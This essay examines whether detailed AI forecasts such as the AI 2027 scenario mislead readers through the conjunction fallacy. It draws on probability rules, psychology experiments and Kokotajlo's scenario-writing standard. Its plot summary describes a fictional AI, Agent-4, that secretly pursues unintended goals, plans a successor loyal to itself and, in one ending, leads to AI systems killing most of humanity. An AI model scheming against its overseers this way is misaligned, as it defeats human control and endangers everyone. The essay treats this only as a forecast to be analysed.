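# Detailed AI scenarios and the probability of their details: the conjunction critique and the multiple-stage reply

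## What the dispute is about and the probability rules it uses

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence are stories with specific dates, events, actors and numbers. Critics hold that each added detail makes such a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Others answer that splitting a forecast into many steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities can make almost any future look improbable, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy.

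Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, report that proponents value scenarios because they force critics to name the steps they find implausible, while sceptics contend that individually plausible steps can make up an implausible whole. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) These positions are compatible, because a story can help locate a disagreement and still have almost no chance of happening as written. People run into trouble when they infer the probability of the thing the story is about from the probability of the story, or the reverse.

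### AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published online on 3 April 2025 as one of many possible futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project after leaving in 2024. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded a policy group in Washington; Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

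The text is written as a chronicle, with headings that start at "Mid 2025", "Late 2025" and "Early 2026", switch to single months from January 2027, and end in 2030. The story and its margin notes contain many numbers. AI agents of mid-2025 score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Kokotajlo and colleagues included some of these details only to be concrete. In a note about the kind of contract that ties the leading AI company to the Department of Defense, they write that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely arrangement, and that they simply wanted something specific.

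The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds the world's largest data centres and uses its AI models to do AI research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its successor, Agent-2 (the weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who has them can run it). In March Agent-3 writes code better than any human. By September a single copy of Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at once. Agent-4 has also developed goals in training that OpenBrain never intended, and it secretly plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers find signs of this, and in October a whistleblower passes their memo to the *New York Times*. A joint committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether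 to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and officials come to depend on Agent-5. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with more transparent models. In April 2028 it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field, with a small group of executives and officials in control. A treaty with China follows, and by about 2030 there is a world government dominated by the United States.

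A forecast like this has a core outcome and incidental details. The core outcome is the broad claim that the story illustrates, for instance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by a given year. An incidental detail is anything in the story that could be false while the core outcome still happens. The protest in Washington is clearly incidental. The 6–4 vote presumably is too, since the authors wrote it both ways. Other details are harder to classify.

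### Conjunctions, conditions and chains

The argument uses only four pieces of probability theory. To illustrate them, suppose that it rains on 40 of a commuter's 100 working days, and that the train is late on 30 of those 40. P(A) means the probability that A happens, as a number from 0 to 1.

The conjunction rule limits how likely two things can be together:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

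Suppose it rains on 40 days and the train is late on 30 of them. The second number can't exceed the first, because every rainy day with a late train is a rainy day. For the same reason, a combination of events can't be more probable than any one of its parts, and judging it more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. Nobody in this dispute rejects that rule. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland granted that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even when it is unlikely.

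Conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The vertical bar means "given". The train is late on 30 of the 40 rainy days, so the probability of a late train given rain is 75%. If the train is also late on 6 of the 60 dry days, it is late on 36 days in 100. The unconditional probability of a late train is therefore 36%, less than half the probability given rain.

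Turning that formula round gives the chain rule, which extends to a sequence of any length:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the commuter misses a meeting on 20 of the 30 days with both rain and a late train, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.667, or 20%. Each factor after the first is the probability of an event given that all the earlier events have happened.

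Two events are independent when learning about one tells you nothing about the other. In symbols, P(B | A) = P(B), and the chain rule shrinks to a plain product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the chance of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Rain and late trains are not independent, so multiplying their unconditional probabilities, 0.4 × 0.36, gives about 14%, less than half the true 30% chance of both.

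Events in a story about AI also affect each other's probability, though not always in the same direction. If a model codes better than any human, a model that does research better than any human is more likely to arrive soon after. But after the theft of Agent-2, the White House in the story tightens OpenBrain's security, which makes a second theft less likely than the first. A forecaster who ignores these links and multiplies the events' separate probabilities can get a result that is too high or too low. Where earlier events mostly make later ones more likely, the result is too low.

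The method behind *AI 2027* is close to the chain rule in narrative form. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present, wrote what they thought would happen in one period, and then built the next period on it. They scrapped the result and started over many times. Each period is therefore a guess conditional on all the earlier ones. Even if a writer picks the most likely continuation at every point, the whole story can have a tiny probability, because each uncertain choice multiplies the running total by a number below 1. These numbers probably also get smaller as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, the authors could rely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in their story, and they call those dynamics much less predictable.

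### The most likely year and the median year

The date is itself a detail, and "2027" has caused confusion of its own. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates two ways of summing up a forecast. The modal year is the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived. An invented forecast shows how far apart they can lie:

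| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| Later, or never | 38% | – |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher probability. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2029, so 2029 is the median. Someone with this forecast can sincerely call 2027 the most likely year and also think there is a 75% chance that the milestone will not be reached by the end of 2027.

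The gap between the peak and the halfway point arises because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today but could happen decades from now. Each of those distant years has too little probability to move the peak, but together they have enough to move the halfway point later. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader's question on its blog, added a reason specific to AI. Growth in computing power and the human research workforce slows the further ahead one projects, which spreads the uncertainty over still more years.

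The difference already mattered for *AI 2027* on the day it was published. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the scenario on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway AI progress had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which on the natural interpretation means roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. That probability covers only the pace, without plot details such as spies or whistleblowers.

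The scenario's foreword had no sentence spelling out the modal year until November 2025. When the group later released a new model, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old modal year with the new median. In the same post, the AI Futures Project calls the comparison wrong but concedes that the mistake was easy to make, because the group had given little prominence to its old medians or its new mode. Part of the apparent delay in those articles was only the difference between a mode and a median.

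### One story worked through

Take a core outcome with a probability of 30%, say that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by some given year. A writer turns it into a story with five details: spies steal a model, a whistleblower goes to the press, the government sets up a committee, the committee splits over what to do, and a rival company is two months behind. Let each detail be 50% likely, given that the core outcome happens and that all the earlier details are true. The chain rule gives the probability of the whole story:

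0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 × 0.5⁵ = 0.009375

If a story starts at 30% and gains five details, each an even bet, its probability falls to 15%, 7.5%, 3.75%, 1.9% and finally about 0.9%, even though none of the details is far-fetched. Five safer details, at 90% each, would still lower it to about 18%, and twenty even bets would lower it to roughly three in ten million. *AI 2027* has far more than twenty details, so the probability that every sentence of it comes true is negligible, whether its core outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

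One error is to treat the 0.9% as the probability of the core outcome. This leaves out another 29.1 percentage points, the probability that AI does outperform the best researchers but at least one of the five details is wrong. For example, nobody might steal anything, or the rival might be a year behind. If the core outcome happens, there is still a 31 in 32 chance that the story is wrong in at least one detail, so even a forecaster who is right about the core should expect to get some detail wrong.

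The product can't be used as the probability of the core outcome, because the outcome can happen without any one of these details. A necessary detail would have a probability of 100% given the outcome, and each of these has 50%. The same multiplication does estimate the probability of the core outcome when the steps are all necessary and together sufficient, and the forecaster estimates how likely each step is given the steps before it.

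An admiring reader can make the opposite error. This reader starts out thinking the core outcome is 30% likely, reads the story about the spies and the committee, finds it coherent, and raises the estimate to 50%. But the 30% already covered every way the outcome could happen, including this story, so being able to picture one of those ways adds nothing to the total.

The reader can be right to raise their estimate, but the justification is narrower than it feels. If they had never thought of this route to the outcome, the original 30% was too low. The exact story can account for at most 0.9 percentage points of the correction. Any larger increase has to come from an estimate of the whole family of similar routes, or from evidence, such as measurements of how fast AI is improving at research. Those measurements would be just as relevant to the core outcome without the whistleblower and the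 committee in the story.

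## The argument that detail makes a scenario convincing and less probable

The critique of detailed scenarios makes two claims. The first is that the full story will almost certainly not happen as written, which is true of any detailed scenario and is no reason to doubt its core outcome. The second is that readers finish the story believing in the core outcome more strongly than the evidence warrants. The second claim could turn out to be false, and the critique is weak without it.

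In its strongest form, the argument is that a good scenario writer picks events that fit together, so that each supplies a cause or motive for the next, and readers mistake this fit for likelihood. A power shortage, a research method that stops working or a financial crash could each delay AI progress by years, but a story in which progress races ahead has no scenes showing them. Readers therefore compare a vivid future with alternatives they haven't pictured. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and intelligent, and better writing may make it worse.

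### How *AI 2027* persuades, according to Marcus

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that *AI 2027* uses storytelling where it should use forecasting. He finds it very effective as fiction and mostly approves of its purpose, which he takes to be frightening people into action. But he wishes people took it less seriously, and notes that even the American vice president, JD Vance, claims to have read it.

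Some of the techniques he lists are stylistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues mix lines that belong in a thriller, such as "The President is troubled", with interactive graphs and citations, which reminds him of Michael Crichton's novels. They begin in fairly neutral language and later switch to emotional language that describes the AI systems as if they were people.

With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus identifies other techniques that hide gaps in the scenario. Each model from Agent-1 to Agent-5 is more impressive than the last, but he finds almost nothing about how anyone would build them. Agent-2 improves daily because data centres full of its copies write new training examples, known as synthetic data. Marcus answers that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to do the same for a question such as what would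 happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs in memory and in "neuralese recurrence", which supplements a model's written reasoning with a denser internal form of thought. Where a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the story moves to the White House and, in place of an argument, offers the belief of the president and his advisers, who have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent.

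Marcus briefly compares readers of *AI 2027* to people answering the Linda problem, a psychology question on which most participants judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He writes that people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are not so good at estimating probabilities from them.

Marcus's best evidence comes from an appendix to *AI 2027* on when AI will write code better than any human. It gives forecasts from two individuals and a team. All of them allow for dates much later than 2027, even beyond 2050, and only one puts the chance of arrival by 2027 as high as 50%. Marcus complains that none of this doubt comes through in the story. A reader who finishes the story expecting superhuman coding by the end of 2027 is more confident than most of the forecasters in the appendix. A story that follows a single timetable can't show whether its date is the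 most likely one (the mode) or the one by which arrival is as likely as not (the median).

Much of the rest of Marcus's essay is about AI rather than storytelling. He recalls that people once expected driverless cars everywhere by 2017, and he doubts that reliable AI agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025. These arguments against the core outcome would apply equally to a one-sentence forecast, and AI progress can prove them right or wrong without settling whether the story misleads anyone. In another argument separate from the one about narrative, Marcus calls the scenario a "house of improbable longshots" and multiplies eight guessed probabilities of 5% each to put its darkest ending near zero.

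The authors agree that the form affects readers. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end, and that the team had this in mind. He also thinks Alexander's rewriting contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. The team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings come after the same rapid progress through most of 2027, so a reader who gives them equal weight may still be overconfident about the date.

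A danger can feel more pressing without seeming more probable, as when a fire drill gets people to look for the exits without making them think a fire is more likely. But Lifland believes *AI 2027* did change people's forecasts. He thinks many readers moved in the right direction, towards believing that superhuman AI could arrive quickly, although some fixed on 2027 exactly. Marcus also thinks such stories spread the belief that AGI is imminent, and he complains that this helps AI companies raise money. He and Lifland disagree about whether the readers who changed their minds are now closer to the truth.

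### Why an added detail can feel like support

The general complaint long predates *AI 2027*. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) warned that futurists could get people to believe elaborate predictions by surrounding a few strong claims with unsupported ones. The title refers to the weight a forecaster should feel with every added detail.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1981 experiment in which participants ranked the likelihood of several things that Ronald Reagan, then the new American president, might do. Sixty-eight percent thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Cutting federal support sounded like something Reagan would do, but supporting unwed mothers did not. In Yudkowsky's view, the two impressions averaged out, and the plausible half made the implausible half easier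 to accept.

Yudkowsky proposes adding the improbabilities of a scenario's details instead of averaging them. A claim's improbability can be measured by how many coin tosses in a row would have to come up heads to be equally unlikely. In his illustration, a cut in support for local governments is as unlikely as one toss coming up heads, or 50%, and support for unwed mothers is as unlikely as four, or about 6%. If the two are independent, the pair is as unlikely as five, or about 3%. Averaging one and four would give two and a half tosses, or about 18%. That would make the pair look nearly three times as likely as support for unwed mothers alone, when it is half as likely.

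Yudkowsky also recalls talking to a man whom a futurist had mesmerised with a theory about universes. In the theory, universes replicate through black holes, and they have evolved so that advanced civilisations make the black holes. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for this particular one. Evidence that universes replicate does not support the claims about black holes and civilisations, even if somebody tells it all as one story. In *Burdensome Details* he advises separating the claims in such a story and asking how anyone knows each one. If someone describes a nanotechnological war that starts when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement, the listener should ask why it will be China. In a companion essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks how many details the reader's favourite futurist tacks on.

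Yudkowsky worries that a reader who has some reason to accept a story's central claim will go on to accept the details around it. Someone who already expects rapid AI progress might, for instance, come to expect that Chinese spies will steal a model. Marcus worries about the reverse, that a reader will accept the central claim because the details are lifelike. Only this second error inflates the reader's estimate of the core outcome.

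Yudkowsky's penalty therefore applies to the full story of *AI 2027*, including its spies and whistleblower, but not to the core outcome. In a related comment under the essay, a reader named Richard wrote that most people who tell detailed stories about the future mean that "something like this will happen", but that some listeners will still mistake the fictional details for the substance of the claim.

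### Experiments with an added detail

The main evidence that detail can raise judged probability comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The two psychologists described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

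Tversky and Kahneman went on to try versions that ought to have made the rule easier to see or to apply:

| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share who favoured the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each statement, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
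| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The rating version checked for a possible misunderstanding. A participant who has to choose between the two statements might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". That reading makes less sense when each statement gets its own rating, yet the result barely changed. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was plain, but much less when the two statements were in a list of eight. With that list, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science still ranked the combination higher.

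Adding a detail does not always make a scenario more convincing. When Tversky and Kahneman told participants only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. With the full description, adding feminism made the bank teller scenario more convincing because it fitted what participants had read about Linda.

A detail can also persuade by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. Was it more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55? Of the students, 58% chose the combination. The share fell to 29% when the combination was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55.

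Adding a motive can also make an act seem more probable. In another problem, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several possible findings. For some students, one of these was that he had killed an employee; for others, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The version with the motive got the higher average rank, although it excludes killings for any other motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that in such problems a motive tended to raise an act's judged probability when it explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind immediately.

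A competent scenario writer looks for details that help explain other events. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 helps explain why a Chinese company is close behind, and the close race explains why a committee might keep using an AI system it has reason to distrust. A list of unconnected events could be just as improbable overall, but it would probably convince fewer people.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates at a Canadian university to estimate the chances of events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many of these analysts had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause.

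| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Congress participants | 0.14% | 0.47% |
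| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Congress participants | 0.22% | 0.36% |

These figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers cannot dominate. In all three cases the combination got the higher estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start with the probability of the outcome given the cause and don't lower it enough. Suppose a forecaster gives a Russian invasion of Poland a 1% chance, and a diplomatic break a 20% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.2%, but the story brings 20% to mind, and even a drastic cut from there can leave the estimate too high. A reader of *AI 2027* can make this mistake at every step. Once Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, superintelligence within a few months may look likely, but the reader still has to discount that for the chance that nothing like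 Agent-4 exists by then.

Each participant in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody could have caught the inconsistency by comparing the two. Yudkowsky concludes that those who saw the scenario needed to recoil from the word "and" and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. He adds that it might have helped the forecasters to think of possible reasons for a diplomatic break. The first correction lowers the estimate for the scenario, and the second raises the estimate for the break alone.

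The group that read the scenario gave invasion and suspension together a 0.47% chance, which implies at least a 0.47% chance of suspension. The other group gave suspension a 0.14% chance. The experiment cannot show which estimate was further off. The two countries kept up diplomatic relations in 1983, but one year without a suspension is too little evidence to distinguish a 0.14% chance from a 0.47% chance. The scenario misled its readers if 0.14% was about right, but if that figure was too low, the scenario reminded them of a danger that the other group had overlooked.

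Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is the conjunction fallacy. Another is that people tend to rate an outcome that takes a series of likely steps as more probable than one that can come about in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. Suppose a plan has seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed if the earlier ones have. The whole plan succeeds about 48% of the time, so failure is slightly more likely. Success can still seem more likely, because it follows one path that a writer can narrate, while failure could happen at any of the seven steps and is improbable at each.

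### Whether the participants were wrong

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, and they acknowledge that the results don't show how common such errors are in general. Other psychologists doubt that many of the answers were errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, point out that "probable" has several everyday meanings, among them "plausible" and "credible". People also assume that a speaker gives information for a reason. Participants don't need Linda's description to apply the conjunction rule, so those who assume the description is relevant will take "probable" in a non-mathematical sense.

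To find out what participants understood by "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then had all 18 explain the word to an imaginary person who spoke German as a foreign language. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility".

Another 20 students read about 200 women who resembled Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None broke the rule, and in a repeat of the experiment only three of 23 did.

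Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed that counting people reduces the error. When they asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% did so, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. They argued that counting individuals makes it easy to see that one group contains the other.

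Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the wording of the question matters more than whether people picture a group. In one version they kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that Linda, chosen at random from them, was a bank teller. Of 24 students, 67% broke the rule. In another version they described only Linda, gave no group size and asked "how many" women like her were bank tellers. Only 16% broke the rule. They also cite evidence that people make the error about 30 percentage points less often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements.

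This objection weakens the comparison between Linda and AI scenarios. Someone who calls *AI 2027* "likely" may mean that it is a credible story, and that is reasonable, but it is an error for the speaker or a listener to turn that impression into a percentage or a date.

The Istanbul result is harder to attribute to wording. Most of the participants made forecasts or plans professionally, they answered on a percentage scale, and none of them had to choose between two overlapping statements. But people who answer in percentages may still not have mathematical probability in mind. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students gave estimates rather than rankings, 67% of them broke the rule.

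Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in a problem that never used the word "probability". They offered 260 students a $25 bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could pick the sequence red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with a green added in front. Every run of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter is the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

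Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply, following an earlier critic, that the students may have thought they were betting on how many greens and reds would come up, in any order. If so, the longer sequence is the better bet, with a chance of about 8% against 4% for the shorter one. Removing the word therefore did not settle the disagreement about what participants thought they were judging.

Later tests have given mixed results. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that fewer people broke the rule in the Linda problem when correct answers earned a small payment, and far fewer did when participants could consult each other, especially in groups of three. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated an experiment on frequency wording that Hertwig and Kahneman had run with Barbara Mellers to settle their disagreement. With 1,032 participants, they found the conjunction effect for Linda despite the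 frequency wording, but not for a second character, James.

The effect therefore appears only for some questions, and people resist it better when they have a reason to check their answer or someone to check it with. A person who reads *AI 2027* alone, with no money bet on a forecast, has neither of these aids.

Another objection, unrelated to wording, is that a statement can teach people something and so change their uncertainty. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue this in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, and Nick Tarleton had already applied the same idea to the Istanbul experiment in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose an invasion of Poland was the only reasonably likely cause of a diplomatic break, and nobody would think of it without prompting. The forecasters who read about the invasion would then know something the others did not, and could rationally give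 a higher probability. The others would have failed to imagine the invasion, but would not have committed the conjunction fallacy.

Another commenter, Hastings, gave a purer example, in which he presented an enormous number and claimed that it has a factor starting with the digit 2. Almost nobody can check that in reasonable time, by hand or by computer. He then named a particular number as a factor, which a computer can confirm in seconds. The more detailed claim now deserves more confidence than the original claim did before he named the number. Richard Kennaway replied that the conjunction rule still holds, because the check provides new information, and anyone who has it should raise their estimates of both claims' probabilities.

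*AI 2027* could work like the named factor for readers who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research, because they now know what to look up. But the analogy is loose, because readers can't check the events of 2027 in advance the way a computer can check a factor by division.

### Imagined outcomes and scenario exercises

The Linda and Poland experiments compare a combination with one of its parts. Marcus's worry depends on a slightly different effect, in which picturing an outcome raises people's estimate of its probability. Older studies of imagination come closer to testing this.

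*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl, one of the prestigious end-of-season games. Predictions of the team's win-loss record showed no such effect.

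Carroll asked some participants to explain the event as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no difference. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine, even if nobody has worked out why it would happen. If he is right, a scenario could strengthen readers' belief in its core outcome even where its causal links are weak. That would fit Marcus's complaint that *AI 2027* moves from one Agent to the next without explaining how anyone would build the next one.

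The results have limits, though. Carter won, so if imagining his victory made students more confident of it, it moved them towards what happened. A difference between people who imagined opposite results also doesn't show whose minds changed. In the football experiment, the bowl prediction shifted but the prediction of the same team's season record did not, and a forecast of when AI will outperform the best human researchers might behave like either one.

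Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe to it later. The cable television result is less troubling, because a homeowner who imagines using a service may learn whether they would like it, whereas imagining an arrest gives no evidence of how likely an arrest is.

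None of these studies can show that the higher estimate was too high. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock described a way to do so in a 2005 book on the forecasts of political experts. He had experts work through scenarios for the futures of countries they knew, including Canada and Japan, and give probabilities for outcomes that excluded each other and covered every possibility. These probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the scenario exercises they added up to more. Each future had become more believable as the experts thought it through, and they had not lowered the probabilities of the other futures enough to compensate. The effect was greatest among the eclectic, open-minded experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who otherwise tended to forecast best.

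Marcus faults *AI 2027* for offering no serious analysis of alternatives. A second story in which AI progress stalls would at least show readers a different future but, given Tetlock's result, they might then find both stories more likely than they should. To correct for that, they would have to divide a total probability of 100% among rapid progress, stalled progress and everything that neither story covers.

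### Readers of AI scenarios

None of the participants in these experiments read an AI scenario. Most read a sentence or two or did a short exercise, whereas *AI 2027* is a long narrative with notes, graphs and research supplements. Its length could strengthen the effect by supplying more causes and motives, or weaken it because sceptical readers, like Marcus, find more to object to. Lifland's impression that many people updated doesn't resolve this, because we don't know what they would have believed after reading the same evidence in a plain report.

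The size of the effect does not carry over either. Adding the invasion of Poland raised the average estimate by a third of a percentage point, more than tripling it. For someone who starts with a 30% estimate of a core outcome, adding a third of a point would make no noticeable difference, while tripling the estimate would bring it to 90%. The experiments give no reason to prefer either way of applying the result.

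It is also hard to say when a reader of *AI 2027* believes too much. In the Linda problem, the conjunction rule identifies an inconsistent answer, and in Tetlock's exercises, a total above 100% does. A reader who moves from 20% to 40% on AI outperforming the best researchers by 2030 has broken no rule of probability, so a critic who calls the move excessive needs an independent view of what the evidence supports. This makes Marcus's comparison with the appendix more useful than his comparison with Linda, since the appendix at least provides numbers to compare with the impression the story leaves.

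Wording the question in terms of frequencies could help with part of the problem. A forecaster might ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI outperforms the best human researchers by a given year, and in how many of those futures Chinese spies also steal a leading model. Most people would probably see that adding the theft cannot raise the count. But this wording doesn't help them judge whether the count for the core outcome should be 10 or 60, so people who overestimate that outcome would still give too high a number.

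A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of three texts: *AI 2027*, a plain report with the same measurements and forecasts, or an equally vivid story in which AI progress stalls. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the same core outcome by the same date, and again some weeks later. If readers of *AI 2027* gave higher estimates than readers of the report, the narrative would have made the outcome seem more likely without providing more evidence. If the story of stalled progress lowered estimates by a similar amount, vivid storytelling could push forecasts either way, depending on which story people read.

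## What scenario authors say their stories claim

Whether readers of a scenario end up too confident depends partly on what its authors asked them to believe. Four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published a similar story and set a standard for judging it. He expected its details to turn out wrong, but he meant it as a serious attempt to work out what would happen.

### Kokotajlo's standard of 2021

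In August 2021, while at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on imagined histories of AI. His covered 2022 to 2026. He said he wanted it to be as realistic as he could manage, meaning that he knew of no other trajectory that was "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible" to him (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote it year by year, taking the earlier years as given, as he later did with *AI 2027*.

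He worked forwards because storytellers usually have an ending in mind and arrange events to reach it, while real events aren't arranged to reach an ending or win an argument. He also thought that most serious conversation about the future of AI was too abstract. Even the stories people had found helpful gave no dates, durations or numbers.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that at numerous points he kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

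Kokotajlo therefore already agrees with a critic who calls such a story improbable. The conjunction rule makes every story with that much detail improbable, including any rival the critic might write. Suppose Kokotajlo's story has a probability of 0.01% and the best rival has 0.005%. His story will almost certainly turn out wrong, but it is twice as likely as the rival. To object on Kokotajlo's terms, the critic has to pick an event, propose a replacement that is just as specific, and argue that the replacement is clearly more likely.

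He challenged anyone who later treats the divergence as evidence against his judgement to produce their own story from 2021 that is equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair answer to someone who mocks a wrong date in hindsight, but less fair to someone who thought in 2021 that nobody could forecast AI in such detail. That person would have declined to write a story, perhaps rightly, and so has none to offer.

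Kokotajlo's standard also doesn't measure how likely the core outcome is. Suppose there are only 99 possible futures, all equally detailed. In one, which has a probability of 2%, AI progress is fast. In each of the other 98, which have a probability of 1% each, progress is slow for a different reason. The fast story easily meets the standard because it is twice as likely as any other, yet the probability of slow progress is 98%. With different numbers, the most plausible single story could instead make fast progress look less likely than it is. The probability of fast progress is the sum of the probabilities of all the futures that contain it, but the standard compares futures only one at a time.

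This test also depends on what the author can imagine. Kokotajlo asked only whether he was aware of a more plausible story, so a writer who can't imagine how progress might stall would honestly pass the test with a story in which progress continues.

Daniel Kokotajlo first posted the story as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The subtitle uses "median" loosely. A median date has half the probability on either side of it, but possible plots have no order, so none of them can be the median. He presumably meant that events in the story moved at about the pace he expected.

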